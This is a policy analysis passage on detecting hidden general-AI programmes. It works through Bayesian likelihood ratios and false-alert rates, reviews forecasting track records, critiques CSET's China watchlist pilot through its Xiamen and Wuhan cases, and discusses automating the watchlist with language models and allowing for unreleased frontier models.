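The silent team and the compute purchase may not be independent signs. If a chatbot company has taken over the laboratory, stopped its researchers from publishing and ordered chips for a new product, then one innocent event, the takeover, has produced both.

If the two signs were independent, 2 per cent of innocent laboratories and 24 per cent of those with a hidden programme would show both, giving the pair a likelihood ratio of 12. If takeovers and similar events raise the figure for innocent laboratories to 4.8 per cent, the ratio drops to 5. The odds become 1/9 × 1.125 × 5 = 0.625, a probability of about 38 per cent, so the same evidence no longer makes a hidden programme more likely than not.

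Treating related signs as independent is probably the easiest serious mistake to make with a watchlist. Ten weak signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds by almost 58 if they were independent. If all ten came from one news report about one new building, they should count only once.

### What a missing sign is worth

The absence of a sign also has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of not seeing the sign if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of not seeing it if the hypothesis is false. For the compute purchase this is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, so its absence would lower the estimate from 10 per cent to about 5. If all three signs were missing, and independent, the estimate would fall to just under 2 per cent.

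Finding a public statement of the goal hardly raises the estimate, but finding none halves the odds, because the analyst assumed that 90 per cent of laboratories with a hidden effort would announce the goal anyway. Such a laboratory might well keep quiet about its goal too. If the analyst lowered the 0.9 to 0.7, the ratio for silence would become 0.3 / 0.2, and silence would raise the estimate to 14 per cent. A sign should not be on the list if a small change to one guess reverses its meaning.

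The analyst also has to distinguish events that didn't happen from events that nobody saw. Poor coverage makes a lack of reports less reassuring, but it doesn't weaken the reports that do appear. Suppose open sources reveal only half of all large purchases. The chance of seeing one is then 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Seeing a purchase still has a ratio of 3, but seeing none now has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.9, so the estimate only falls to 8 per cent.

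That changes if a secretive laboratory also hides its purchases better than an ordinary one. If open sources reveal a quarter of the secret purchases and half of the ordinary ones, a reported purchase has a ratio of only 1.5. For each watchlist entry, analysts should therefore record roughly how much of the activity the sources would catch and whether a secretive laboratory could avoid them.

### False alerts

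Suppose a watchlist checks 150 search terms every week, and each term has a 1 per cent chance of raising an alert when nothing relevant has happened. This would produce 150 × 52 × 0.01 = 78 false alerts a year. If the terms behave independently, 78 per cent of weeks will have at least one false alert. If two real events a year set off one alert each, 78 of the 80 alerts will be false. Even quite good search terms can produce mostly false alerts when real events are very rare.

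An analyst who has read 40 false alerts by summer will probably skim the next one. A watchlist that produces many false alerts also gives analysts good reason to fear crying wolf, which the CIA aid lists among the reasons they hesitate to warn.

Cutting the list to 30 terms would reduce false alerts to about 16 a year. Analysts could instead sort the 150 terms into 50 groups of three, with each group covering one development, and raise an alert only when at least two terms in a group fire in the same week. That would produce fewer than one false alert a year.

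But the second approach, which requires at least two of the three terms to fire, also misses more real events. If each term has a 60 per cent chance of catching a real event, at least one will fire 94 per cent of the time, but at least two will fire only 65 per cent of the time. The reduction in false alarms also depends on the terms being independent, and search terms usually aren't. One newspaper article about general AI could easily set off all three. A group of terms therefore works better if they are used to search different kinds of source, such as papers, tenders and job notices.

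### Six signals that RAND rated

Sarma and colleagues rated six signals that people often cite in arguments about how soon AGI will arrive. These include scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in compute | High | Compute is necessary for new abilities but doesn't guarantee them |
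| Capital investment | High | Investors can be irrational |
| Forecasts of AGI moving earlier across several methods | High | Definitions vary, and the people taking part are a biased sample |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may break if designs, training methods or tests change |
| Predictions of a specific date | Low | Nobody has a track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
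| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Different disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is. Sarma and colleagues say the ratings do not measure how well a signal predicts a date.

An analyst therefore can't turn "high" into a large likelihood ratio. The world's AI compute would keep growing whether or not one Chinese laboratory had a hidden programme, so for that question the signal has a ratio close to 1. The signal is more useful for judging whether AI in general will keep improving. The top two signals also overlap, since investors' money pays for much of the compute. An analyst who counted both in full would repeat the mistake of treating signals with a shared cause as independent.

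The difference between the third and fifth rows is useful when writing up an estimate. Sarma and colleagues trust the direction in which forecasts have moved much more than any date the forecasters give. The same will often apply to a watchlist. An analyst may have good grounds to say that a hidden programme looks more likely than it did in January, but little basis for saying when it will succeed.

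### How well people anticipate AI milestones

Analysts' likelihood ratios depend on what they think ordinary progress would produce. If they underestimate that progress, a routine achievement will look like evidence of something extraordinary. Forecasters have often made this mistake with AI.

Between 2021 and 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an experiment in forecasting AI test scores. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records on other subjects, systematically guessed too low. On tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems, the real scores were near the top of the range forecasters had thought possible. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt himself did best, while superforecasters from another platform, Hypermind, did worst. By the second year the machine-learning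 researchers had improved, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute found much the same in a larger tournament. In 2022 it collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of those 38 were about AI reaching particular levels on tests. On average, experts in the subject had given the actual outcomes a 24.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters had given them 9.7 per cent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Experts had given that an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

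The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did. Because the forecasters didn't underestimate progress in every technology, an analyst shouldn't correct for their errors by adding a few years of progress to every prediction.

The institute has since set up a panel of experts and superforecasters who answer new questions about AI every month. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI to score 33 per cent on a hard set of programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, by solving five of only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three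 different ones, so the jump was smaller than it first seemed.

A survey in the spring of 2026 went out of date even faster. Experts and superforecasters predicted the length of software task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time, on METR's measure of task length. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

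*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems, on 20 November 2026. The forecasters were right that this was more likely than not, but it happened about 14 years before the deadline.

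Epoch AI found that median forecasts of AI performance at the end of 2025 were about right on two tests, one of AI research engineering and one of advanced mathematics, and fairly close on two others. They were 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills, which Epoch AI attributes partly to respondents who reasoned from how hard the test seemed and ignored the existing trend. Timing helped make the forecast for the mathematics test, FrontierMath, more accurate. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model gave a median for the end of 2025 that o3 had already beaten by the end of 2024. Later respondents, who knew about o3, predicted much higher scores.

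Such errors could make an indicator on a watchlist seem like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose that in 2022 an analyst gave a laboratory with a hidden programme a 20 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and used the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent for a laboratory without one. A gold medal would then have had a likelihood ratio of almost 9, and would have raised the analyst's estimate of the chance that a laboratory had a hidden programme from 10 per cent to about 49 per cent. In fact, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in 2025 and announced it openly.

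Analysts can set the "if false" figure simply by extending the current trend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that only extended the trend. Combining people's estimates also helps, since the group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, although it did not beat the algorithm either. Colleagues should therefore write down their estimates separately before discussing them.

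But a median can hide the answer of the one person who has noticed something. James Williams, a former director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, writes in the foreword to Grabo's book that accurate and timely warning has most often come from a minority. An analyst can use the median as the estimate and still record the most extreme answer and the reasons for it.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw. Its results therefore don't support giving the best forecasters of test scores more say over the prior as well.

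### Are invented probabilities worth having?

Many people object to this kind of arithmetic because the inputs are made up. Nobody has observed enough laboratories running secret general AI programmes to know that 40 per cent of them would stop publishing. The 60 per cent in the example comes from multiplying several guesses together, but an official who sees it in a briefing may mistake it for a measurement.

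The objection is right about the final figure. The analyst would have reached 23 per cent by starting from 5 per cent and treating the two main signs as sharing a cause, or 77 per cent by starting from 20 per cent and treating them as independent. All of these inputs are defensible, so reporting "60 per cent" alone would be misleading.

A forecast can also be misread when readers don't know exactly what the question asked. The expert panel's first report included a 23 per cent figure that looked like the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised this reading, because the question had asked people to predict what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. Someone who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23 per cent of the panel to disagree, would also have answered 23 per cent. Comments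 on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) record that the institute changed the wording after the criticism.

An analyst who leaves the numbers out is still guessing. Calling a chip purchase "suspicious" implies that it is more likely under one hypothesis than another, but colleagues can't tell by how much. If the analyst writes down a probability of 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second, a colleague who knows the chip market can object that half of all such laboratories overbuy, so the 0.2 should be 0.5. The ratio then falls from 3 to 1.2, and the purchase should come off the list.

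There is also evidence that people can attach sensible probabilities to events. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although the study found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. This is only partly reassuring, because a hidden programme, unlike those questions, may never be resolved, so analysts may get no feedback on their estimates.

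Likelihoods are also awkward to forecast because they are conditional. The analyst has to estimate how probable a sign is if the laboratory has a hidden programme. This matters to anyone who hopes to have an AI make the estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. An analyst can reasonably ask an AI to suggest rival explanations or check the arithmetic, but should look closely at any likelihoods it proposes.

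The sensible compromise is to use rough ratios, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10, and report a range along with the assumptions that affect it most. In the example, the analyst could say that the chance of a hidden programme is between a quarter and three-quarters, depending on the starting estimate and on whether the team's silence and the chip purchase have the same cause. More argument is unlikely to settle the starting estimate, but the analyst can look for a shared cause, perhaps by finding out whether the laboratory has a new owner.

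## Running the list: the China pilot and its two test cases

Once analysts have chosen their indicators, someone has to check them against new documents week after week. For the 2022 pilot, Hannas and colleagues designed a system to do this for Chinese AI and built part of it. They also published two cases from their early searches, neither of which began with an automatic alert. They counted the case about Xiamen University as a success and the one about the city of Wuhan as a failure.

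### From source to alert

Hannas and colleagues started with a seed list of organisations that seemed to be working towards general AI. They chose these organisations for their professional standing, achievements, published research and stated aims. The list has 30 entries but only 29 organisations, because the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation appears under both mainstream AI and brain-computer interfaces.

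They then added Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors found through a few keyword searches of Chinese journals. They used email addresses to confirm where the institute scientists worked, and then put all the data into spreadsheets and later a relational database, which stores people, organisations and the links between them in connected tables. An analyst could use it to find, for example, which scientists at one institute had written papers with Huawei staff.

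The team also had to work out which names referred to the same person or organisation. One Shanghai institute goes by both the CAS Institute of Neuroscience and the Shanghai Institute of Neuroscience. "Pengcheng" can be a state laboratory in Shenzhen or the given name of Li Pengcheng, a brain researcher in Wuhan, because different Chinese characters are spelled the same way in the Latin alphabet. Papers in English are even harder, because many give only a surname and initials, and "Zhu, S." could be many people. For the 2023 follow-up, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, the team could not match 30 per cent of first authors on English-language papers to their Chinese names.

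Mistakes with names can create false signs. If an analyst merges the records of two scientists who share a name, the database will show a collaboration that never happened. If a productive scientist starts signing papers differently and the analyst doesn't notice, that scientist will seem to have stopped publishing.

The team wrote three lists to guide the searches: 31 general signs, 20 research topics, and just over 150 keywords, most of them in both English and Chinese. People use the first two lists to decide where to look and to think of keywords, but the computer searches only for the keywords, so it will miss any sign that nobody has turned into a keyword. The team planned to keep the keyword list between 100 and 200 terms, including some scientists' names. They took that range from the Swadesh lists, short sets of basic words that linguists use to compare languages.

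The system periodically searches the internet, the database and a large collection of scholarly papers for the keywords. For selected web searches, a program sends queries to search engines, removes duplicates and picks out the results most likely to be relevant. Another program collects news from Google News and LexisNexis and plots how often each topic comes up. A match produces an alert, which a person reads to decide whether anything belongs in the database. The team also wanted to survey AI experts from time to time and use their answers to rank the results.

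Much of this was still a plan in 2022. Hannas and colleagues had begun building the news tool and wrote that the system would be fully operational once it had a stable owner, funding, expert benchmarks and mature software. They published no thresholds for raising an alert and no count of useful and useless alerts, so outsiders can't judge how well the automatic part worked.

### Faults in the keyword list

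Several Chinese entries on the list would find the wrong documents or miss the right ones.

| English entry | Chinese entry | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | 建筑搜索 | *Jianzhu* means buildings. The usual term for designing neural networks automatically, 神经架构搜索, uses *jiagou* |
| Embodiment | 体现 | *Tixian* is an everyday verb meaning "to reflect" or "to show", so it would match huge numbers of ordinary articles |
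| Cross-domain generalization | 跨域概括 | *Gaikuo* means summarising. AI researchers use *fanhua* (泛化) for generalisation |
| Awareness; consciousness | 意识 for both | The same search runs twice |
| Parameter | 参数 | Appears in almost any machine-learning paper |
| Superintelligence | 超智能 | Misses 超级人工智能, the term in Huawei's investment plan |

The entry for "architecture search" is a mistranslation, since the list correctly uses *jiagou* for "cognitive architecture". Someone apparently translated the words one at a time without checking how Chinese engineers use them. The stock-market entry for RSI does less harm because the list also includes recursive self-improvement, so the error would only add a lot of financial news to the results.

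The keyword list's omissions matter more. It includes "brain transplant", "brain in a vat" and "prisoner's dilemma" but has no entry for large language models, pre-trained models or multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. Yet the seed list describes several of these, including a Baidu language model with 260 billion parameters and a Huawei one with 200 billion. It also quotes Alibaba's research academy calling very large pre-trained models a breakthrough on the way to general AI. An analyst who relied on the keyword list in 2022 would have found a document about language models only if it happened to contain one of the listed keywords.

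A search for the list's exact terms would also miss Alibaba's June 2021 announcement that it wanted the world's leading AGI model. Alibaba's phrase for general AI was *tongyongxing de rengong zhineng*, which has two more Chinese characters than the list's term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

In 2022 the team treated the Chinese term as different from the English "AGI", but Hannas and Chang later told Kuo in an interview, *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, that Chinese documents use the two interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. An analyst should therefore search for both. A match also means less than it did in 2021. AGI has since become part of national policy, as the Jamestown Foundation describes, so officials and companies have more reason to repeat the term.

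The team tested its translations for authenticity for the 2023 study. Anyone reusing the 2022 list could search a Chinese journal database for each term and read the first 20 results, which would catch most of the errors in an afternoon or two.

### Xiamen: collaboration without a programme

The AGI researcher Hugo de Garis once ran an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China. A 2017 survey of the world's AGI projects excluded it because it appeared to have ended when de Garis retired in about 2010, and the survey's 2020 update did not include the university either. In 2021, Hannas and colleagues checked whether the work had resumed.

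They found a revived Institute of Artificial Intelligence with unusually many tenured or tenure-track posts. It researched computer vision, pattern recognition and cognitive science, and had agreements with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. One professor had said that the key to AGI was solving "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. The institute and Tencent had jointly said that combining different kinds of data would lead to AGI. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, was a visiting professor, and at least five members of de Garis's team of 20 still worked at the university.

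The team also counted papers that Xiamen researchers wrote with staff at five organisations it associated with AGI: 93 with Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with the Institute of Automation and 11 with Alibaba.

These counts show that Xiamen researchers work with the companies, but not what they work on. All five organisations do a great deal of ordinary AI research. A paper written with Tencent on recognising faces in photographs would add as much to the total as one on building an AI that could run experiments. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that the papers show "the existence of collaboration networks only". They also didn't count the same companies' papers with other universities, so nobody can tell whether 93 is a lot.

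The statements about AGI are better evidence because they at least concern the right subject, but a professor who calls a problem the key to AGI may just be explaining why the problem matters. The team also found that Xiamen researchers kept publishing on AGI topics after de Garis left, although never more than 16 papers in a year. Most of the other findings would fit any ambitious AI department.

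They didn't find an active AGI programme, but they called this "likely a distinction without a difference" because the university seemed to be moving back towards AGI research. If the lack of a programme makes no difference, it is hard to see what finding could have counted against the idea. A fairer test would run the same searches on three similar universities with no history of AGI research. If those searches produced much the same evidence, the Xiamen findings would mean very little.

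In CSET's 2023 study of 850 papers on abilities that general AI might need, Xiamen was not among the 12 most productive institutions, the last of which had 35 papers. The earlier search was still modestly useful because it showed that the team could quickly look into a named university and find that an old survey was no longer complete.

### Wuhan: the signs the team missed

In mid-2021 Hannas and colleagues ranked Chinese organisations by the number of AI papers they had published in Chinese journals. They were surprised to find three from Wuhan, a large inland city, in the top 20.

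| Organisation | 2015 rank | 2015 papers | 2020 rank | 2020 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan University School of Information Management | 1 | 1,037 | 2 | 1,249 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 42 | 345 | 17 | 632 |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology | 25 | 459 | 20 | 595 |

They treated this as a sign of Wuhan's emergence, but the numbers don't show the city rising. The most productive of the three had slipped from first place to second. Together, the three published 34 per cent more papers in 2020 than in 2015, while the top 20 as a whole published 47 per cent more. Renmin University in Beijing had climbed much faster, from 80th to 7th. The ranking also compares whole universities with single schools, so an organisation's position depends partly on how the team cleaned up the names.

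The team had also set aside a more striking sign, two grants so large that it left them out when it added up Chinese funding for brain-related AI in 2020. Using incomplete data from China's National Natural Science Foundation, it counted 69 grants totaling $8.1 million in 2018 and 49 totaling $5.6 million in 2019, an average of a little under $120,000 each. The two excluded grants gave $10.2 million to Luo Qingming for a system to map whole brains and $2.8 million to Li Pengcheng for imaging the brain's connections. Both men worked at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan.

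Luo's grant alone was bigger than the 2018 total. The two outlier grants totaled $13.0 million, nearly as much as the other 118 grants combined ($13.7 million). A warning analyst should look at such outliers first, even though it makes sense to leave them out when calculating a typical grant. The team should have kept separate records of the average and the exceptions.

There were other signs. Liu Kai, then a professor in Wuhan, had sponsored annual Chinese AGI conferences since 2016, and an unusually large share of attendees came from the city's institutes. In May 2021 the Wuhan Artificial Intelligence Computing Center opened. That month the Institute of Automation, Huawei and the city's East Lake high-tech zone announced plans for a Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform. In July the institute unveiled Zidong Taichu, a model that works with images, text and sound, and ran it on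 the new centre's computers.

Hannas and colleagues blamed the miss on the lack of a robust monitoring system. They added that China has a history of moving sensitive research inland, citing the nuclear weapons complex at Mianyang as the classic example. But the comparison fits poorly, because officials and companies announced the Wuhan project publicly and put "general artificial intelligence" in its name.

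### Would the list have caught it?

A way to find out is to compare each Wuhan sign with the lists published in 2022.

| Sign | Available from | Would the lists have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| High counts of AI papers | 2015 | No. There is no entry for an organisation's total output |
| Two very large grants | By 2020 | Only if a person read the grant records. "Increased budgets" is a general sign, but neither grant's title contains a keyword |
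| Annual AGI conferences | 2016 | Yes. AGI seminars are a general sign, and "general artificial intelligence" is a keyword |
| Opening of the computing centre | May 2021 | Perhaps. Concentrated compute is a general sign, but the centre's name contains no keyword |
| Plan for the General AI Platform | May 2021 | Yes. Its name contains a keyword |
| Launch of Zidong Taichu | July 2021 | Yes. Its makers described it as general AI |

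A working news search would therefore have found Wuhan in May 2021, when the partners announced the platform. That would have been valuable, but the project was already under way by then. To forecast the platform, the team would have had to rely on the earlier signs, which look much weaker without hindsight.

The earlier signs also have little in common except the city. Luo mapped brains, while the Institute of Automation and Huawei were building a large model on new computers. An analyst who followed up Luo's grant in 2020 would have found a well-funded neuroscience laboratory but not the platform. The conferences would have led the analyst to Liu, who had left his Wuhan university by 2018 and later joined another in the north-eastern province of Liaoning.

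In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook cities that seemed just as promising but never produced a big AI project. Hannas and colleagues mention in an endnote that the computer science college at Sichuan University, in Chengdu, had jumped from 18th to 5th in the same ranking, a steeper rise than any in Wuhan except that of Wuhan University of Technology. If a big AI project had appeared in Chengdu, people could have called that jump the sign everybody missed.

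Analysts could test the list fairly by settling its entries in advance and using them to rank ten inland cities, based only on documents from before May 2021. They would then check where large projects later appeared. If Wuhan ranked near the top, the list would have some value for forecasting. Someone who didn't already know where the projects appeared would have to do the ranking, which rules out most specialists on Chinese AI.

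### Wuhan after 2021

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), the team's follow-up study of the city, found that much of what the partners had announced now existed. The AI computing centre had grown from 100 petaflops to 400 by September 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). A supercomputing centre had opened next door. The Institute of Automation led a new research institute in the same zone, with plans for 200 researchers, and Peking University had opened another with Zhu Songchun as its chief scientist.

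Zhu's group was building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which software agents stand in for people. Its developers said it could represent millions of people and let officials try out a policy before applying it in the real city. Hannas and colleagues see this as a possible route to AGI, because an AI that interacts with a realistic environment might learn things it can't learn from text. They expect Beijing to extend the project to other cities if it succeeds.

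The later evidence confirms that Wuhan became a serious AI centre, but the evidence that it was pursuing general AI is much weaker. Zhu said the simulator would help manage very large cities and monitor the movement of people. A government with no interest in AGI might well pay for that. The city's AI plans also concentrate on factories, hospitals and other local users. This fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's view in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that China gives priority to long-term development and that American companies are the ones racing.

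The computing centre is also small. One Nvidia H100 chip does about one petaflop at the precision commonly used to train AI. If Wuhan's 400 petaflops are measured at that precision, the centre has the equivalent of about 400 H100s, compared with about 81,000 at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The 30 exaflops that local officials projected for the whole city in 2025 would equal only about 30,000. Those resources could support useful research, but an analyst would be more likely to find China's largest training runs at other sites.

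A seed list also goes out of date. DeepSeek, for example, only started in 2023. Of the four developers that matter most in accounts of Chinese AI in late 2026 (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba), only Alibaba was on the list in 2022. The list did name Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, as a leader of a Beijing research institute, so an analyst who followed people as well as organisations could have found Zhipu. To find DeepSeek, they would have needed to search regularly for new companies.

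### Did the pilot continue?

The research continued, but there is no public sign that the watchboard did. The follow-up study of Chinese papers came out in 2023, but CSET said its labour-intensive approach was unsustainable and called for more automation and institutional support. In May 2025, Hannas and colleagues wrote that the United States and its allies still lacked a reliable system to track China's AI progress. The group's report on embodied AI followed in December 2025, according to CSET's *Peer Watch*. These studies cover particular subjects and do not report changes from month to month.

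A newer CSET project uses a narrower and more regular source, Chinese military procurement documents. According to CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026), its researchers have analysed thousands of these documents to see what AI goods and services the armed forces want and who supplies them. Tenders are a good source for a watchlist because a buyer has to describe what it needs. But these tenders cover only the military, so they will reveal little about a commercial laboratory that automates its own research.

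Other organisations run regular trackers. ASPI, an Australian think tank, compares countries' research in dozens of technologies and updated its tracker in March 2026 (The Strategist, *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, 2026). In July 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched the second version of a platform that monitors the risks of leading models, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The Australian tracker is monitoring in the pilot's sense, because it has no defined end state. Concordia's platform is closer to a watchlist, because it reports when models cross set thresholds, but it measures risk rather than progress towards general AI.

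### Eleven people and no owner

Hannas and colleagues thought a modest team could produce timely warnings about Chinese AI or any other priority technology. They proposed 11 people:

| Job | Number |
|---|---|
| Chinese linguists who search the internet | 2 |
| Linguist with subject knowledge, for commercial databases | 1 |
| Linguist who checks quality and enters data | 1 |
| Linguist-analysts who write and brief | 2 |
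| Database manager | 1 |
| Software engineer or data scientist | 1 |
| Editor and graphic designer | 1 |
| Project manager | 1 |
| Person to work with outside experts | 1 |

Six of the 11 are linguists, and most of them need at least level 3 Chinese on the US government's scale, roughly enough to work professionally in the language. This reflects the team's view that the most useful facts are in Chinese and that few American analysts can read them. But nobody on the list is assigned to test Chinese models. For the example target, AI that completes month-long research projects, at least one person should know how to run such a test and recognise when a company has overstated its own results.

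Finding an organisation to take on the work was harder. Hannas and colleagues wrote that no intelligence agency was suited to the job, that there was no will to create a new organisation, and that joint task forces tend to last only months. They offered their methods to any non-commercial American or allied organisation willing to take them on. By their account, China has watched foreign science and technology through open sources since 1958, with a staff of about 100,000. An 11-person team could keep one list up to date, though it would not close that gap.

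### What language models change

Most of the pilot's linguists would have spent their time finding and reading Chinese documents, and AI can now do much of this. The best models of late 2026 can read far more Chinese text than six people could, and can classify documents by their meaning instead of their exact words. A model would recognise both Alibaba's unusual phrase for general AI and the standard one, and would not confuse an article about office buildings with one about neural networks.

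Intelligence agencies were slow to adopt AI for warning work. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, April 2025) found that people still did most of this work in the US and Britain, with AI tools limited to specialised uses. The paper rated tracking risk indicators as one of the two most promising uses of AI, because software can take in more data, and more kinds of it, than an analyst can. But people could explain their judgments more easily, and it was clear who was accountable for them.

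They also found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises, because such events are rare, the records are patchy, and a leader may act on impulse. Examples are even scarcer for general AI. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend using several models, comparing their results, and treating each output as a data point for the analyst, not as finished intelligence.

On a watchlist, this means giving the model a narrow task. For the worked target, an analyst could have it check whether each new tender, job notice or company statement describes AI agents that design or run experiments without supervision. The model would also copy out the Chinese sentence that supports its answer. A linguist could check that sentence in seconds and discard the alert if the sentence didn't support it.

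Translation still needs care where a phrase has two meanings. The partners in the 2021 Wuhan platform said it would provide *zizhu kekong* general AI, which Hannas and colleagues translated as "autonomous and controllable". In Chinese policy writing, the phrase usually describes technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, but an English reader could easily think the partners meant AI that acts on its own. A model can make the same mistake in fluent English, so the alert should include the original words and any other plausible reading.

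It is harder to check for useful documents the model has missed than for documents it has wrongly passed on. Suppose a model reads 10,000 items a week, passes 50 to a linguist and rejects the rest. If the linguist reads 100 of the rejected items at random and finds nothing useful, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of the rejected items are useful, but that could still be almost 300 items. A better check is to mix in old documents that the model ought to catch, such as the Wuhan announcement with the names and dates changed, and count how many it finds. The changes matter because a recent model's training data may include what happened in Wuhan.

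Names also remain a problem. A model asked for the Chinese characters behind "Zhu, S." may pick the most famous Zhu without indicating that the match is uncertain. An analyst should let the model suggest a match but require separate evidence, such as an employer or an email address, before recording two names as one person in the database.

A second model does not always provide an independent check either. If one model translates an article and another summarises the translation, the second will repeat the first one's mistakes, so it should work from the Chinese original.

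An automated watchlist can also stop collecting new information without anyone noticing. The 8 April daily report on *AGI/ASI Frontiers*, a website run by AI agents (Observatory Agent Phenomenology, 2026), begins with a note that web search was down and that the agents had filled the report with material from the previous week. Without that note, a reader would have seen a normal page of news and assumed that the search had run. Every watchlist report should therefore record which sources the system reached that day, so that an analyst can tell a quiet day in China from a broken search.

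## From signs to a warning that someone can use

Even when every search runs properly, analysts collect only what somebody has published, and AI developers often use their best models internally before announcing them. An analyst warning a government has to allow for these hidden models, then show an official that the available evidence is worth acting on.

### Models that outsiders can't see

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", the model its customers used that autumn. OpenAI had started the work only a week earlier.

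International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that later that month OpenAI said its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, without saying which ones. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results, but still gave no name or release date for the model that wrote them. An analyst who followed only released models would not have known about this ability until September, and could not have examined most of the results until October.

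The manuscripts are good evidence because mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them after a day because of a sign error and revised 14 more, but this hardly weakens the evidence. The model's reliability is harder to judge. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so if each group of results answers one problem, it succeeded on roughly one in 11. The true rate could be higher, because the company published only the results it considered significant.

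The cost of the results also matters, because a laboratory can afford to use a cheaper ability every day in its own research. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single AI agent produced nearly all the results from one prompt, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Navier–Stokes proof had taken a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars.

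OpenAI had given a similar clue before. The results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came from an internal version of Astra, which the company described as its next major model. An analyst can therefore treat surprising research results as a sign of an unreleased model. But this works only when a developer wants publicity, and a Chinese laboratory could have the same ability and choose to publish nothing.

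Hidden models also distort estimates of how fast AI is improving. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared.

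Analysts can make a rough allowance for a hidden lead. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed assumed that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate:

length inside the company = length for the released model × 2^(hidden lead in months / 4)

Suppose a Chinese laboratory's best released model can handle 40-hour projects. A hidden lead of four months would mean the laboratory had a model that could handle 80-hour projects, and a lead of eight months would raise that to 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The laboratory might then be close to the worked example's target of month-long AI research projects while outside testers were still reporting week-long ones. This calculation is crude, partly because research may be harder to automate than the software tasks behind the trend, but an analyst who reports only the released model's score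 is assuming that there is no hidden lead.

### Evidence that companies withhold

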